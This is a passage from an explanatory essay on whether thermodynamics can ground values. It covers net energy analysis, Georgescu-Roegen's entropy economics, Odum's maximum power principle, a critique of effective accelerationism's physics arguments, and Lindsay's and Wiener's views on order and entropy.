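|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | Less than 1 |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Solar electricity | 4.2 | Less than 1 |

An official choosing among these four would have ranked oil shale first using Study A's figures and rejected it using Study B's. Some analysts stopped counting at the point where a fuel reached mass distribution. Others included the fuel left in the ground, workers' commutes, or new towns in remote places. Canfield reported that analysts considered where to set this boundary the hardest problem in the field.

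Supporters pointed out that inflation does not affect a British thermal unit. In one study, the net-energy yield of American crude oil had fallen to a tenth of its original level over 40 years while the price stayed fairly steady, so the decline was visible in the energy figures but not in the price. But the supporters did not want energy analysis to replace economic and political judgement. Importing oil looked extremely attractive by net energy alone, even though the embargo had just shown that supplies could be cut off.

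GAO's *DOE Funds New Energy Technologies Without Estimating Potential Net Energy Yields* (1982) shows that little had changed. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the research programme, had not carried out the analysis the law required and questioned whether the method was feasible or useful. The department rejected GAO's recommendations, and Congress lost interest after budget cuts.

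Researchers have continued to dispute which energy inputs to count. In 2016 Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk, who included energy for labour and capital, calculated that solar panels in places like Switzerland return only about 0.8 units of electricity per unit of energy invested. Marco Raugei and colleagues replied in 2017 that the calculation contained errors and double counting, and that the true return was roughly ten times higher. They also objected to comparing the 0.8 figure with figures for nuclear power that counted fewer inputs.

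Emergy also still has committed supporters. Ulgiati (2026) presents it as a basis for environmental policy, arguing that the biosphere's total support for a process is an important measure of its productivity and sustainability. Energy analysts and emergy analysts have often criticized each other's bookkeeping, but Herendeen (2004) knew of only one study that had applied both methods consistently to the same system, his own 1996 paper with Mark Brown. A policymaker who uses either method to choose between projects still has to decide how much a cleaner river or a cheaper house is worth.

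### Georgescu-Roegen and the enjoyment of life

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen took thermodynamics as seriously as Odum did but rejected the energy theory of value. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he called the belief that only energy matters the "energetic" dogma and blamed the energy crisis for reviving it.

Georgescu-Roegen's main book, *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process*, appeared in 1971. Economics textbooks showed production and consumption as a circle in which money and goods flow forever. He objected that no physical process works like that. An economy takes in low-entropy resources, such as ore and fuel, and gives out high-entropy waste, such as rust, smoke and heat. By the first law of thermodynamics, the amounts of matter and energy don't change, but people can make less use of the waste than of the resources.

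If that were the whole story, the economy would be a machine for making rubbish. Georgescu-Roegen thought its true product was not physical at all, but the enjoyment of life. He wrote this as an equation:

enjoyment of life = enjoyment of consumption + enjoyment of leisure − drudgery of work.

None of these terms is a quantity of energy. He argued that low entropy is necessary for a thing to be useful, but not sufficient. His example was poisonous mushrooms, which are as highly ordered as edible ones, but which nobody wants to eat.

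He called his approach "bioeconomics", though he did not think biology could replace economics. Mayumi (2009) quotes his denial that he was following "the prevailing fashion of reducing everything to a biological basis". Humans depend on tools that are not part of their bodies, and he held that markets, money and credit developed along with those tools and have their own logic.

The earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as humanity uses, so it is not running down like an isolated box of gas. Georgescu-Roegen knew this, and distinguished the flow of sunlight, which people can't use ahead of time, from stocks of coal and ore, which one generation could dig up almost completely. Thermodynamics doesn't set a date for the end of growth, because that date depends on how well people learn to capture sunlight and how fast they use up materials.

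Economists such as Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz replied to this kind of pessimism with models in which capital can substitute for natural resources. In a simple version, output is K^0.8 × R^0.2, where K is capital and R is the flow of resources. An economy can then keep output constant while halving its resource use if it has 19% more capital, or while cutting resource use to a thousandth if it has 5.6 times as much capital. Georgescu-Roegen objected that machines are made of materials and process materials. Melting a tonne of scrap steel takes nearly 400 kWh of heat, no matter how many furnaces a company owns. Stiglitz answered in 1997 that nobody takes these models literally at their limits and that they are meant for the next 50 or 60 years. Substitution may well keep consumption rising over that period, but Georgescu-Roegen was interested in a much longer period, so part of their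 disagreement was about the time horizon.

### Does matter run out?

Georgescu-Roegen thought that matter, like energy, gradually becomes unusable. Coins wear thin and tyres leave rubber on the road, and nobody can gather up all the particles. He generalized this into a "fourth law of thermodynamics". Under this law, complete recycling is impossible, and a closed system, which exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings, cannot do mechanical work at a constant rate forever. The earth is very nearly a closed system. According to Fondazione Micheletti's *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen (1906-1994)*, he gave it this grand name jokingly, but he repeated "matter matters, too" countless times.

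Physicists do not accept it as a law. The second law allows people to collect scattered matter if they have enough free energy, just as they can unmix two gases by doing work. For a substance that makes up a fraction x of the atoms in a mixture, the least work needed to extract one mole is RT log(1/x), where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. For copper at one atom in a million and 20 °C, this is only about 0.15 kWh per kilogram. Robert Ayres, a physicist by training, argued in 1999 that an economy with a steady supply of solar energy could keep recovering materials from its waste indefinitely. Living things have used sunlight to recycle carbon and nitrogen for billions of years.

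But recovery in practice can take far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Recovering a kilogram of copper at that concentration would mean processing about 300 tonnes of rock or rubbish. If grinding took 10 kWh a tonne, that step alone would use 3,000 kWh, about 20,000 times the minimum. Small losses also add up, so if people recycle 90% of a metal each time, only 35% is left after ten rounds. Georgescu-Roegen was therefore wrong to state the loss of matter as a law of physics, but right that energy accounts can miss a shortage of materials. Weber had made a similar point about iron and copper when he reviewed Ostwald.

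### From ultimate means to ultimate end

Daly, who had studied under Georgescu-Roegen at Vanderbilt University, put physics and values on a single scale in the 1970s. The *ultimate means*, at the bottom, are the low-entropy matter and energy that people need for everything and can't create. Intermediate means, such as tools, factories and skilled labour, come next, followed by intermediate ends, such as health, education and comfort. The *ultimate end*, at the top, is whatever is good in itself and gives the other ends their importance.

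At the bottom of the scale, physics describes the ultimate means, and technology turns them into tools. Economics deals with the use of those tools to satisfy people's ends, while ethics and religion, at the top, concern which ends deserve priority. Daly complained that economists worked only in the middle. In his view, they saw no physical limit to growth because they ignored the bottom, and they had no idea of when people might have enough because they ignored the top.

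An energy theory of value is an attempt to measure the ends at the top of this scale by the energy at the bottom. The scale does not identify the ultimate end. Daly, a Christian, thought people needed something like religion to identify it.

His own proposal was a steady-state economy, with roughly constant numbers of people and goods and a low flow of resources through it. The government would set a quota for each major resource, auction the right to extract it, and set a maximum and minimum income. Unlike the technocrats' energy certificates, this scheme leaves prices to the market once the government has set the quotas. Science can help set them by estimating how much timber a forest can grow or how much carbon dioxide would change the climate by a given amount, but it can't determine how much change is acceptable or what the maximum income should be.

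Daly also tried to measure whether growth was still worthwhile. In 1989 he and John Cobb published an Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare, which subtracts costs such as the loss of natural resources from consumption. Costanza reports that, by this index, American growth had been "uneconomic" since 1975, because GDP kept rising but welfare did not. The result depends on what Daly and Cobb chose to subtract and at what price. They stated these choices openly, and economists have argued about them since.

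### The share of future generations

If people use up a resource permanently, someone has to decide how much each generation gets. Georgescu-Roegen wrote that every Cadillac built today uses low entropy that could have gone into ploughs, and so means fewer lives in the future. The physical part of this claim is that the same steel and fuel can't go into both, which leaves open how much the future lives should count against the Cadillac.

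Suppose a country has 1,000 units of a mineral that it can neither replace nor recycle, and that doubling a generation's share does the same amount of good whatever its size. A planner gives each generation a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, and then finds the division that does the most good in total. Each generation should use a constant proportion of what is left:

| Weight relative to the previous generation | First generation | Fifth | Tenth |
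|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 66 | 39 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

All three plans eventually use the same 1,000 units, but the first generation's share falls from 500 to 10 as the weight rises from 50% to 99%. Sharing the mineral equally doesn't remove the difficulty. Ten generations would get 100 units each, but if there is no last generation, equal shares of a finite stock are zero.

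Technical facts still matter, because if chemists find a cheap substitute for the mineral, the first generation can use more of it without harming anyone. Many economists expect later generations to be richer and think this is a reason to give their extra consumption less weight. Georgescu-Roegen was much less confident about technology. He thought later generations, who can't bid in today's markets, would get a fair share only if living people learned to sympathize with them. He wanted governments to stop making weapons and people to give up fashion and demand goods that last.

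He didn't claim that physics required any of this. At the end of a 1975 essay, he suggested that humanity's destiny might be a short, exciting and extravagant life, and that amoebas could then inherit an earth with plenty of sunshine.

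## Nature's direction as a goal: from maximum power to effective accelerationism

Georgescu-Roegen left open whether humanity should have a short, extravagant life or a long, modest one. Other writers argue that living systems tend to increase some physical quantity, such as the useful energy they obtain per second, and that people should therefore help increase it. Howard Odum based an ethic on this kind of argument, as did the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc).

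### Lotka and the flow of energy

The American mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka published two short papers on energy and evolution in 1922. He thought the laws of thermodynamics were not enough to predict the course of events. "They tell us that certain things cannot happen", he wrote, but they leave open what does happen (quoted in Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). He thought natural selection could help to fill this gap.

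In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, Lotka started from Boltzmann's remark that living things compete for available energy. A species that is better at capturing energy and using it to survive and reproduce will become more common. At first it may only take energy from its competitors. But if some energy is going unused by any organism, a species that can tap it will also spread, and the total energy flowing through living things will rise.

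The flow can also rise without more living matter. Lotka calculated that American farms produced enough food each year for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year instead of one, the same fields could feed twice as many people, although no more wheat would be standing in them on an average day.

He concluded that natural selection tends to maximize the flow of energy through living systems, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". Because selection can only work on the variants that arise, he thought it probable, but not certain, that evolution as a whole also tends to maximize this flow. He added that where the energy supply is limited, the most economical organism has the advantage. He also admitted that nobody had yet established what "compatible with the constraints" meant.

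That phrase allows for cases like the cactus, which uses very little of the sunlight that falls on a desert. A biologist can explain this by the lack of water. But if every shortfall counts as the effect of a constraint, no observation could count against the principle.

In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does imply that organisms need available energy, but the further claim that organisms which harvest more of it do better is biological and has exceptions. A tumour takes more energy than the healthy tissue around it and grows rapidly until the patient and the tumour both die. Whether the tumour counts as a success depends on whether one counts cells or patients, and over what period.

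Lotka noticed that humans had made matter circulate faster through living things. He asked whether they had been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature" and thought it likely, but he did not say they had a duty to continue.

### The maximum power principle

Odum wondered why photosynthesis is so inefficient. In 1955, he and the physicist Richard Pinkerton proposed that organisms give up efficiency to gain speed. Engineers face the same trade-off. Physics Today (1984) gives the example of a water-driven paddle wheel, which reaches full efficiency only if it has unlimited time.

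Odum and Pinkerton's example was a pulley with a basket on each end of the rope. Rocks in one basket go down and pull up coal in the other. If the coal weighs nearly as much as the rocks, almost no energy is wasted, but the baskets move very slowly. If the coal is very light, it rises quickly, but each trip delivers little coal, and most of the energy becomes heat when the rocks hit the ground.

The efficiency η is the weight of the coal divided by the weight of the rocks. In the simplest model, the baskets move at a speed proportional to the imbalance between them, 1 − η. The rocks release energy in proportion to that speed, and a fraction η of the energy goes into lifting coal. With a constant c, this gives

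- energy intake per second = c(1 − η)
- useful output per second = cη(1 − η).

The output is zero at η = 0, where there is no coal, and at η = 1, where nothing moves. It peaks halfway between, at an efficiency of 50%. With c set to 100, the figures are as follows:

| Efficiency | Intake | Useful output | Share of peak output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 36% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 36% |

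The 50% figure depends on the assumption about speed, which suits a machine held back by drag. If the baskets accelerate freely until the rocks land, a similar calculation puts maximum power at about 62% efficiency. Odum and Pinkerton also accepted that higher efficiency is better where raw materials are scarce, and Odum later argued that some parts of a system can run above 50% to increase the whole system's power. So the principle does not predict one efficiency for every organism.

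The maximum power principle, as Odum called it, holds that the systems that obtain the most useful power prevail in competition. The word "useful" matters because Odum did not think evolution rewards an organism for simply giving off heat. Hall and McWhirter define useful energy as energy that an organism absorbs and uses to survive and reproduce.

As a goal, maximum power conflicts with Ostwald's rule against wasting energy. Suppose the intake and output in the table are daily figures and the machine's owner has 1,000 units of fuel. At 90% efficiency, the fuel lasts 100 days and does 900 units of work. At 50%, it lasts 20 days and does 500. Ostwald's rule favours the slow machine, which gets more work from the same fuel, and maximum power favours the fast one, which does more work per day. A lighthouse keeper who gets one fuel delivery a year would prefer the slow machine, while an ambulance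 crew would prefer the fast one.

### How good is the evidence?

Odum said that the principle was very hard, perhaps impossible, to test directly. Hall and McWhirter, who support it, describe several later studies. In one, Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration in columns of forest in Puerto Rico. They predicted that the energy left after respiration would be greatest at a middle elevation, because trees at sea level photosynthesize most but also respire most in the heat, while clouds reduce photosynthesis near the summits. The prediction was correct, and conditions seemed best at about 800 metres.

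This is good evidence of a trade-off but weaker evidence that evolution maximizes power, because the less productive forests at sea level have not disappeared. Hall and McWhirter also cite the increasing power of machines, from 0.05 horsepower for a man pushing a lever to about 1.5 million for a nuclear plant in 1970. The figures fit the principle, but also the simpler explanation that people wanted more light, heat and transport and learned how to get them.

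A webinar by Hall and McWhirter lists maximum power alongside several rival principles, including maximum entropy production, minimum entropy production and maximum efficiency. Scientists developed some of these for different conditions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other as descriptions of nature. But pursuing them as goals would often require opposite actions, so someone who wanted to follow nature would have to choose one.

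### Odum's energy ethic

Odum's 1971 book *Environment, Power, and Society* included ten energy commandments. According to Resilience's *Energy ethics for survival of people in nature* (2012), other scientists thought they were some sort of joke. But Odum was serious, and he revised them for the book's last edition in 2007. Resilience's *Care for the earth* (2013) lists fifteen rules from it, including to minimize waste and luxury, share information, treasure genetic and cultural diversity, reproduce only as needed, have faith in self-organization, and maximize "empower", the rate at which emergy flows through a system.

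Unlike many of his predecessors, Odum stated his bridge premise. neoscenes' *back to thermo, social systems, creativity, and, uh, what else?* quotes it from the 2007 book: "System survival makes right and the energy commandments guide the system to survival." This premise closes the logical gap between the physics and the rules, and it also commits Odum to the view that anything the system needs to survive is right.

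On this view, people matter for what they contribute. Odum (1977), in *The Ecosystem, Energy, and Human Values*, measured the value of a thing by the energy needed to make it, provided competition had tested the system that made it. He put a calorie of simple human service at 200,000 calories of sunlight, and a calorie of educated service at 2,000,000. He thought individual freedom was good because it let people try different ways of living, so that humanity could find the ones that maximized its energy flow. He also wrote that what seems evil to people is often "good on the larger scale of the biosphere". Someone who values the biosphere for the creatures living in it would reject these priorities, and the energy figures do not show which side is right.

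Odum's rules also change with the energy supply. He explained in 1974 that fast-growing, wasteful weeds win when plants first colonize a bare field, because there is sunlight to capture and speed matters most. Slower, longer-lived plants replace them once the field is full. He thought societies were similar. "Grow or perish" was the rule, but "only during periods when there are energy sources that are not yet tapped". After that, the same principle would favour stable societies, which he expected to have less competition and a more equal distribution of wealth.

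His political advice changed accordingly. In the 1960s, Hall and McWhirter report, he thought the United States should stay in the race to use fossil fuels, although his graduate students wanted less industry and less pollution. Late in life he recommended a planned reduction in energy use. In a 1981 interview, the *H.T. Odum Transcript*, he considered whether humanity's huge consumption might be useful to the biosphere, since it brought fuels and minerals out of the ground and back into circulation. He also said that Americans would have to cut their population to a quarter of its size to keep the same standard of living on renewable energy.

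These positions are consistent if each maximizes power under different conditions or over a different period. But this flexibility makes the principle less useful for settling disputes. Odum and his students could have agreed on the principle and still disagreed about whether to burn more oil that year, because the answer depended on how much was left and how far ahead they looked.

Hall and McWhirter compare Odum with the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who also judged moral values by whether they helped life grow in power. Nietzsche thought democracy, religion and peace held life back. Odum thought democracy supplied leaders with useful information, that some kinds of religion encouraged growth, and that war eventually harmed mature societies. Neither had measured how much power a democracy produces compared with an aristocracy.

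Odum and his brother Eugene, also an ecologist, wanted to change American farming, and eventually the rest of society, to fit the laws of energy flow. Madison (1997), in *'Potatoes Made of Oil'*, found that other ecologists and the US government largely ignored this programme, although many of the brothers' scientific terms and theories survived.

### England on replication and dissipative adaptation

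The American physicist Jeremy England studied how matter behaves when an outside source, such as sunlight, keeps supplying it with energy. He started from a result that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature,

probability of a process / probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy that the process adds to the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop produces vastly more entropy than that, so nobody ever sees the cloth cool down and push a ball back the way it came.

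In 2013 England applied this to things that copy themselves. If copies appear at a rate g and fall apart at a rate δ, each replication has to raise total entropy by at least k log(g/δ). This minimum is higher for things that multiply quickly and last a long time. England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum possible heat.

His later work compares two states that a driven system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through the equation and finds no mistake in the derivation. Four things affect which state is more likely:

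- how close it is to thermal equilibrium, with closer states more likely;
- how easily the process could run backwards, which also reflects how complicated the route is;
- how much work the system dissipates, on average, on the way there, with more dissipation making the state more likely;
- how much that dissipation varies between routes, with less variation making the state more likely.

England used "dissipative adaptation" to mean the way matter can settle into arrangements it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of work. The effect is real, but the other three effects can outweigh it. Suppose that, compared with another state, one state gains 20 from greater dissipation on the equation's logarithmic scale but loses 25 because the route to it is more complicated. The total is −5, so the first state is about 150 times less likely than the other.

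The derivation requires a system with surroundings at a fixed temperature and an outside source of work. A shaken dish of bacteria in a warm bath meets both conditions, and so does the earth, which is surrounded by cold space and powered by the sun. The universe as a whole does not, because it has no known outside source of energy.

### The effective accelerationist argument

In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, set out the case for effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In outline, it runs as follows:

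1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this principle, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the ones most useful to civilization.
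5. Central control and heavy regulation suppress variety, which makes civilization less able to adapt.
6. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence.

Verdon wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. He expected intelligence to move into other materials to spread through space, where most of the free energy is. He was right about where the energy is, since the earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's output.

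Verdon and Odum differed largely in how much energy they counted as available. Both favoured growth while there was energy left to tap. Odum expected the accessible supply to level off soon unless fusion or breeder reactors worked well, while Verdon included the energy of other planets and stars. Engineers can investigate how much of that energy people could reach, and at what cost, but the answer would not show why anyone ought to use it.

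Verdon supported the fifth step with a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which relates how fast selection raises a population's average fitness to how much fitness varies within it. But greater variety does not guarantee a better result. Suppose ten plants each leave ten offspring. If a gardener replaces five of them with plants that leave only two, the average falls from 10 to 6. Because the plants now differ, selection quickly raises the average, to about 8.7 in the next generation, but this is still below the original 10.

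A better argument for variety is that nobody knows in advance which new products or methods will succeed. This argument is supported by Hayek's work on scattered knowledge and needs no thermodynamics. It is a reason to allow many experiments, but it does not show that every experiment is safe enough to allow.

### Does physics "exponentially favor" growth?

The physics does contain exponentials, but they apply to narrower claims. Crooks's formula compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. It implies that a bacterium that has divided is extremely unlikely to merge back into one, but it does not give the probability of bacteria appearing in the first place. The formula also applies to death, since a dead tree is just as unlikely to reassemble itself as a living one is to shrink back into its seed.

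England's result on replication sets a minimum on the entropy produced for a given rate of growth. Equivalently, it sets a maximum rate of growth that rises exponentially with the entropy produced. But a higher maximum does not necessarily mean faster growth.

Life also doesn't necessarily increase energy dissipation by much. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares a tree with the bare soil that might have been there instead. The tree turns sunlight into chemical energy and then heat, while the soil turns it directly into heat, but the entropy produced is nearly the same. A dark forest may absorb somewhat more light than pale sand, but this changes the total only slightly. Mercury, which has no known life, is smaller than the earth but closer to the sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy.

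Civilization is a poor way to produce as much entropy as possible. Dropping a kilogram of matter into a black hole ten times as heavy as the sun raises entropy about 50 billion times as much as converting the whole kilogram into heat at room temperature. Someone who literally wanted to maximize entropy would therefore drop planets into black holes, including inhabited ones.

Verdon plainly did not want that. His argument begins with matter turning free energy into entropy but ends with civilization turning it into "utility", which is very different. A kilowatt-hour of electricity produces about 12,300 joules per kelvin of entropy in a room at 20 °C whether it runs a heater or a computer that is designing a vaccine. Anyone who prefers the computer must have a reason other than entropy. The LessWrong essay compares judging a civilization by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by the excrement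 it becomes.

Some scientists defend a close link between evolution and thermodynamics. Annila and Baverstock (2026), in *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, argue that energy flows select whatever brings a system into balance in the least time, in economies as well as in living things. But they also describe the paths of evolution as "profoundly unpredictable, even chaotic", so even if their theory is right, it would be hard to use it to choose between two AI policies. The theory also predicts a final state of equilibrium, in which no free energy is left for anyone to use.

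### Would a tendency be a reason to help it?

Even if Verdon were right about the physics, people would still need a reason to assist the tendency he described. One of his readers made this objection with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor describes the nutrient cycle accurately, but nobody would accept it as a reason to let her die.

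An e/acc supporter could answer that the doctor has picked the wrong tendency, since medicine helps civilization grow and cancer does not. But both tendencies are natural, so to rank growth above decay, the supporter has to say what is good about growth, for example that it allows more people to live well. That may be an excellent reason, but it doesn't depend on which way the universe tends.

The word "will" makes this harder to see. Other people may have a reason to respect what a person wills, but a statistical tendency involves no wish to respect. Inevitability would not be a reason to hurry either, just as it was not one for the technocrats.

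Some people who accept similar physics reach the opposite conclusion. Daniels, in *Doomed Entropy Ecology and Living with Integrity*, starts from the principle that systems tend towards the highest rate of entropy production. He treats this tendency as a possible threat to ecological sustainability and explores the "awful possibility" that it dooms humanity.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc uses thermodynamics to impress technologists and gives a philosophical gloss to the interests of wealthy investors. This may explain some of e/acc's popularity in Silicon Valley, but it does not refute e/acc's argument, which could be sound even if all its believers stood to profit.

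### Would anything else last?

The most serious reply is that people may prefer a slower or gentler civilization, but it will not last, so there is little point in aiming for it. Odum thought that people were free to use less energy, but that competitors who used more would overtake them while fuel was abundant. Verdon likewise held that more intelligent meta-organisms would be "naturally statistically favored".

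Competition limits what people can achieve. A country that shuts down its industry may lose a war to one that doesn't, and then be unable to protect anything it values. Anyone who proposes a goal for a society, or for an AI system that has rivals, should ask whether those pursuing it could survive the competition. This is a good argument for keeping enough power to survive, which is often much less than the maximum. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. After a century the slower country's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 27%, but its own output is seven times what it was, so it survives unless the faster country takes its land or fuel.

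Lasting a long time is also different from being good. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have two or three. Their decline shows that celibate communities need a steady supply of converts, but not that the Shakers lived badly. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years, but few people would give up a short future with human civilization for a longer one with only bacteria.

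Verdon argued that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" AIs, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious intelligences. He gave no physical result to support this, and bacteria compete very well without any sign of consciousness. If an unconscious machine were better at capturing energy, the survival argument would favour it over both humans and conscious machines. Anyone who thinks this would be a terrible outcome does not regard success in competition as the final standard.

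People can also change what competition rewards. In an open fishery, the boats that catch the most fish make the most money, until there are few fish left. If the fishing nations agree on quotas and enforce them, the advantage goes to the boats that catch their share at the lowest cost. The owners still compete, and the fish survive. In Lotka's terms, the quota is one of the constraints. Such agreements are hard to make and can collapse when someone cheats, so a supporter of acceleration may doubt that countries could enforce one on AI. The second law can't settle whether that doubt is justified, because it holds whether the agreement succeeds or fails. That judgement depends on inspections, treaties and the incentives to break them.

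## Order as good and entropy as harm

Effective accelerationism treats the second law as a direction for people to follow. Other writers have concluded from the same law that people should resist it, and they regard order as good and entropy as a kind of harm. But they don't all mean the same thing by "entropy", and the meaning affects what their rules require.

### Lindsay's thermodynamic imperative

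The American physicist R. B. Lindsay, who taught at Brown University, proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" in 1959 and was still defending it in the 1970s. Lindsay, in *The Larger Cybernetics*, a talk he gave in December 1970, used entropy in the physicist's sense, as a measure of how far energy has lost its availability for further use. Every time someone lights a cigarette, he said, the chance of lighting another one falls a little. His argument runs as follows:

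1. The availability of energy always declines, and the universe will end in a "heat death" in which nothing more can happen.
2. Living things resist this locally. They "consume" entropy as a refrigerator does, while producing more of it elsewhere.
3. Civilization is a larger attempt to do the same, by making order out of disorder.
4. The attempt must fail in the end, but "the challenge to fight on is still there".
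5. So each person should consume as much entropy as possible, to increase the order around them.

Lindsay thought this rule might deserve a place beside Kant's categorical imperative and the Golden Rule. He did not claim to have proved it, and wrote only that the challenge conveyed a "distinct suggestion" to him. That suggestion depends on the word "fight", which implies that one side deserves to win. Deriving the rule from the second law requires the further premise that order is worth having, which the law does not imply.

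He used the imperative to criticize the unrest of the time. He thought attacks on rational thinking in education amounted to giving up the struggle against the second law. In 1959 he had classed arsonists and murderers as entropy producers, and alcoholics as milder ones, and remarked that people fittingly call an alcoholic disorderly.

These verdicts rely on a different kind of order from the one in thermodynamics. Lindsay admitted that "order" is hard to define and said his argument needed only the availability of energy. But by the physical measure, someone trying to consume as much entropy as possible would do better to make ice than to teach. A million books of a million characters each contain about 8 × 10¹² bits, which correspond to a thermodynamic entropy of less than a ten-billionth of a joule per kelvin. Freezing a 25-gram ice cube lowers the water's entropy by about 30 joules per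 kelvin, several hundred billion times as much.

### What a living body does to entropy

An adult at rest turns about 100 joules of food energy into heat each second. In surroundings at 20 °C, or 293 kelvin, this produces

100 / 293 ≈ 0.34 joules per kelvin

of entropy every second, or about 29,500 a day. A rule to minimize total entropy production would therefore count against being alive. Death would release the energy stored in the body's fat and protein, which is equivalent to roughly three months of living, and then the production would stop.

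Lindsay avoided this conclusion by drawing a system boundary. In a 1972 article, Lindsay, in *The Scientific and Technological Revolutions and Their Implications for Society*, asked people to limit the increase of entropy only within "the system of life of which we are a part". The choice of boundary changes the verdict completely:

| System boundary | Effect of one person staying alive | Verdict |
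|---|---|---|
| The person, their food and the room | Entropy rises by 0.34 joules per kelvin each second | Against |
| The person's body alone | Entropy stays roughly constant, because heat and waste carry it away | In favour, compared with decay |
| The sun, the earth and space | Almost none, because the sunlight that grew the food would have become heat anyway | Neither |

Even if we count only the entropy inside the body, lowering it doesn't reliably favour life. When a 70-kilogram body cools from 37 °C to 20 °C, its entropy falls by about 14,000 joules per kelvin. Freezing the 40 kilograms of water in it would remove another 49,000. A doctor whose only aim was to minimise this entropy would therefore freeze patients rather than treat them.

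The biochemist and theologian Arthur Peacocke explained in *Thermodynamics and Life* (1984) why low entropy is a poor stand-in for life. He pointed out that a perfect crystal at absolute zero has the greatest possible order in the physicist's sense. Its atoms have only one possible arrangement (W = 1), so its entropy is zero. He compared this order to a perfect wallpaper pattern, as opposed to an original painting. He concluded that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for the complex organization of a living thing.

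In his 1972 article, Lindsay recommends the behaviour and institutions that give human life the most widespread and lasting order. He admits that industry's growing use of energy makes entropy rise faster, but argues that a clean environment will require still more energy. This is consistent if human life is what matters and the rest of the universe can absorb the entropy. But his recommendations then rest mostly on concern for human life, and thermodynamics only describes the entropy produced by following them.

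### Useful disorder

Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher at the University of Wisconsin who coined the word "bioethics", spoke at the same 1970 symposium. In *Disorder as a Built-in Component of Biological Systems*, he made two objections to Lindsay's rule. One was that every gain in order, biological or technological, comes with a greater loss of order in the materials and energy that make it possible. People who tried to maximize order would burn more and more coal to make steel for taller skyscrapers, and the waste heat would pollute their surroundings.

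Potter's other objection was that life needs some disorder. Cells copy their DNA very accurately, but evolution would never have occurred without the rare mistakes. Accidents also help science by leading to unplanned discoveries. Potter therefore rejected Lindsay's earlier wording, that everyone should fight constantly and "as vigorously as possible" for more order in their surroundings.

A defender of Lindsay could answer that copying errors are acceptable because they eventually lead to more complex and better-adapted organisms. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend on how far ahead one looks. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a child with a genetic disease gets no benefit from whatever evolution may produce in a million years.

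The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi criticized both men. He thought people could usefully learn from natural science which facts their decisions have to take into account, but that "order" and "disorder" become arbitrary when applied to a society. In *From Thermodynamics to Values*, he took an example from another speaker's paper on the Iroquois religious leader Handsome Lake. According to that paper, Handsome Lake restored order to his people's life and then added "variety" by endorsing schooling, European-style farming and monogamous households. Csikszentmihalyi asked whether the opposites of these things would then count as order. He pointed out that one person's richness can easily be another's disorder, as the history of exploitation shows.

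He found the same difficulty in Potter's account of thinking. Potter had treated a flash of inspiration as a product of disorder, but it could equally well count as an act of ordering, since it makes scattered facts fit together. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American pioneer of cybernetics, went further in *Disorder/Order* (1984), where he was inclined to think that people invent states of order and disorder rather than discover them. That claim is too strong for a gas, whose entropy is a definite number once a physicist has chosen the variables, but it is much more plausible for a classroom, where a teacher and a pupil may disagree about whether a noisy discussion is disorderly.

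### Wiener's islands of order

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about entropy and value before Lindsay and also used the physicist's concept of entropy. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described living things as islands of decreasing entropy in a world where total entropy increases. They stay organized by taking in energy and information from outside.

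He explained the role of information with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches gas molecules and opens a door only for fast ones. By sorting the molecules, the demon could create a temperature difference and drive an engine, seemingly violating the second law. But the demon needs light to see the molecules, and once the light and the gas reach equilibrium, it can no longer see them. It can keep working only if light arrives from outside, as sunlight reaches the earth.

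Wiener's argument about value is more careful than Lindsay's. He did not conclude that anything resisting entropy is good, or even alive, since machines and many astronomical processes that barely resemble life can also create local order. He wrote that whether the second law is a reason for pessimism depends on how much importance people give to the universe as a whole and how much to the islands of local order within it. People naturally care more about what is near, and may succeed in "framing" their values so that brief human lives matter more than anything else.

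Wiener openly treated the system boundary as a choice. He called humans "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but thought decency still matters in a shipwreck. He also distinguished belief in progress as a fact from belief in it as an ethical principle, and noted that someone can hold the first without the second.

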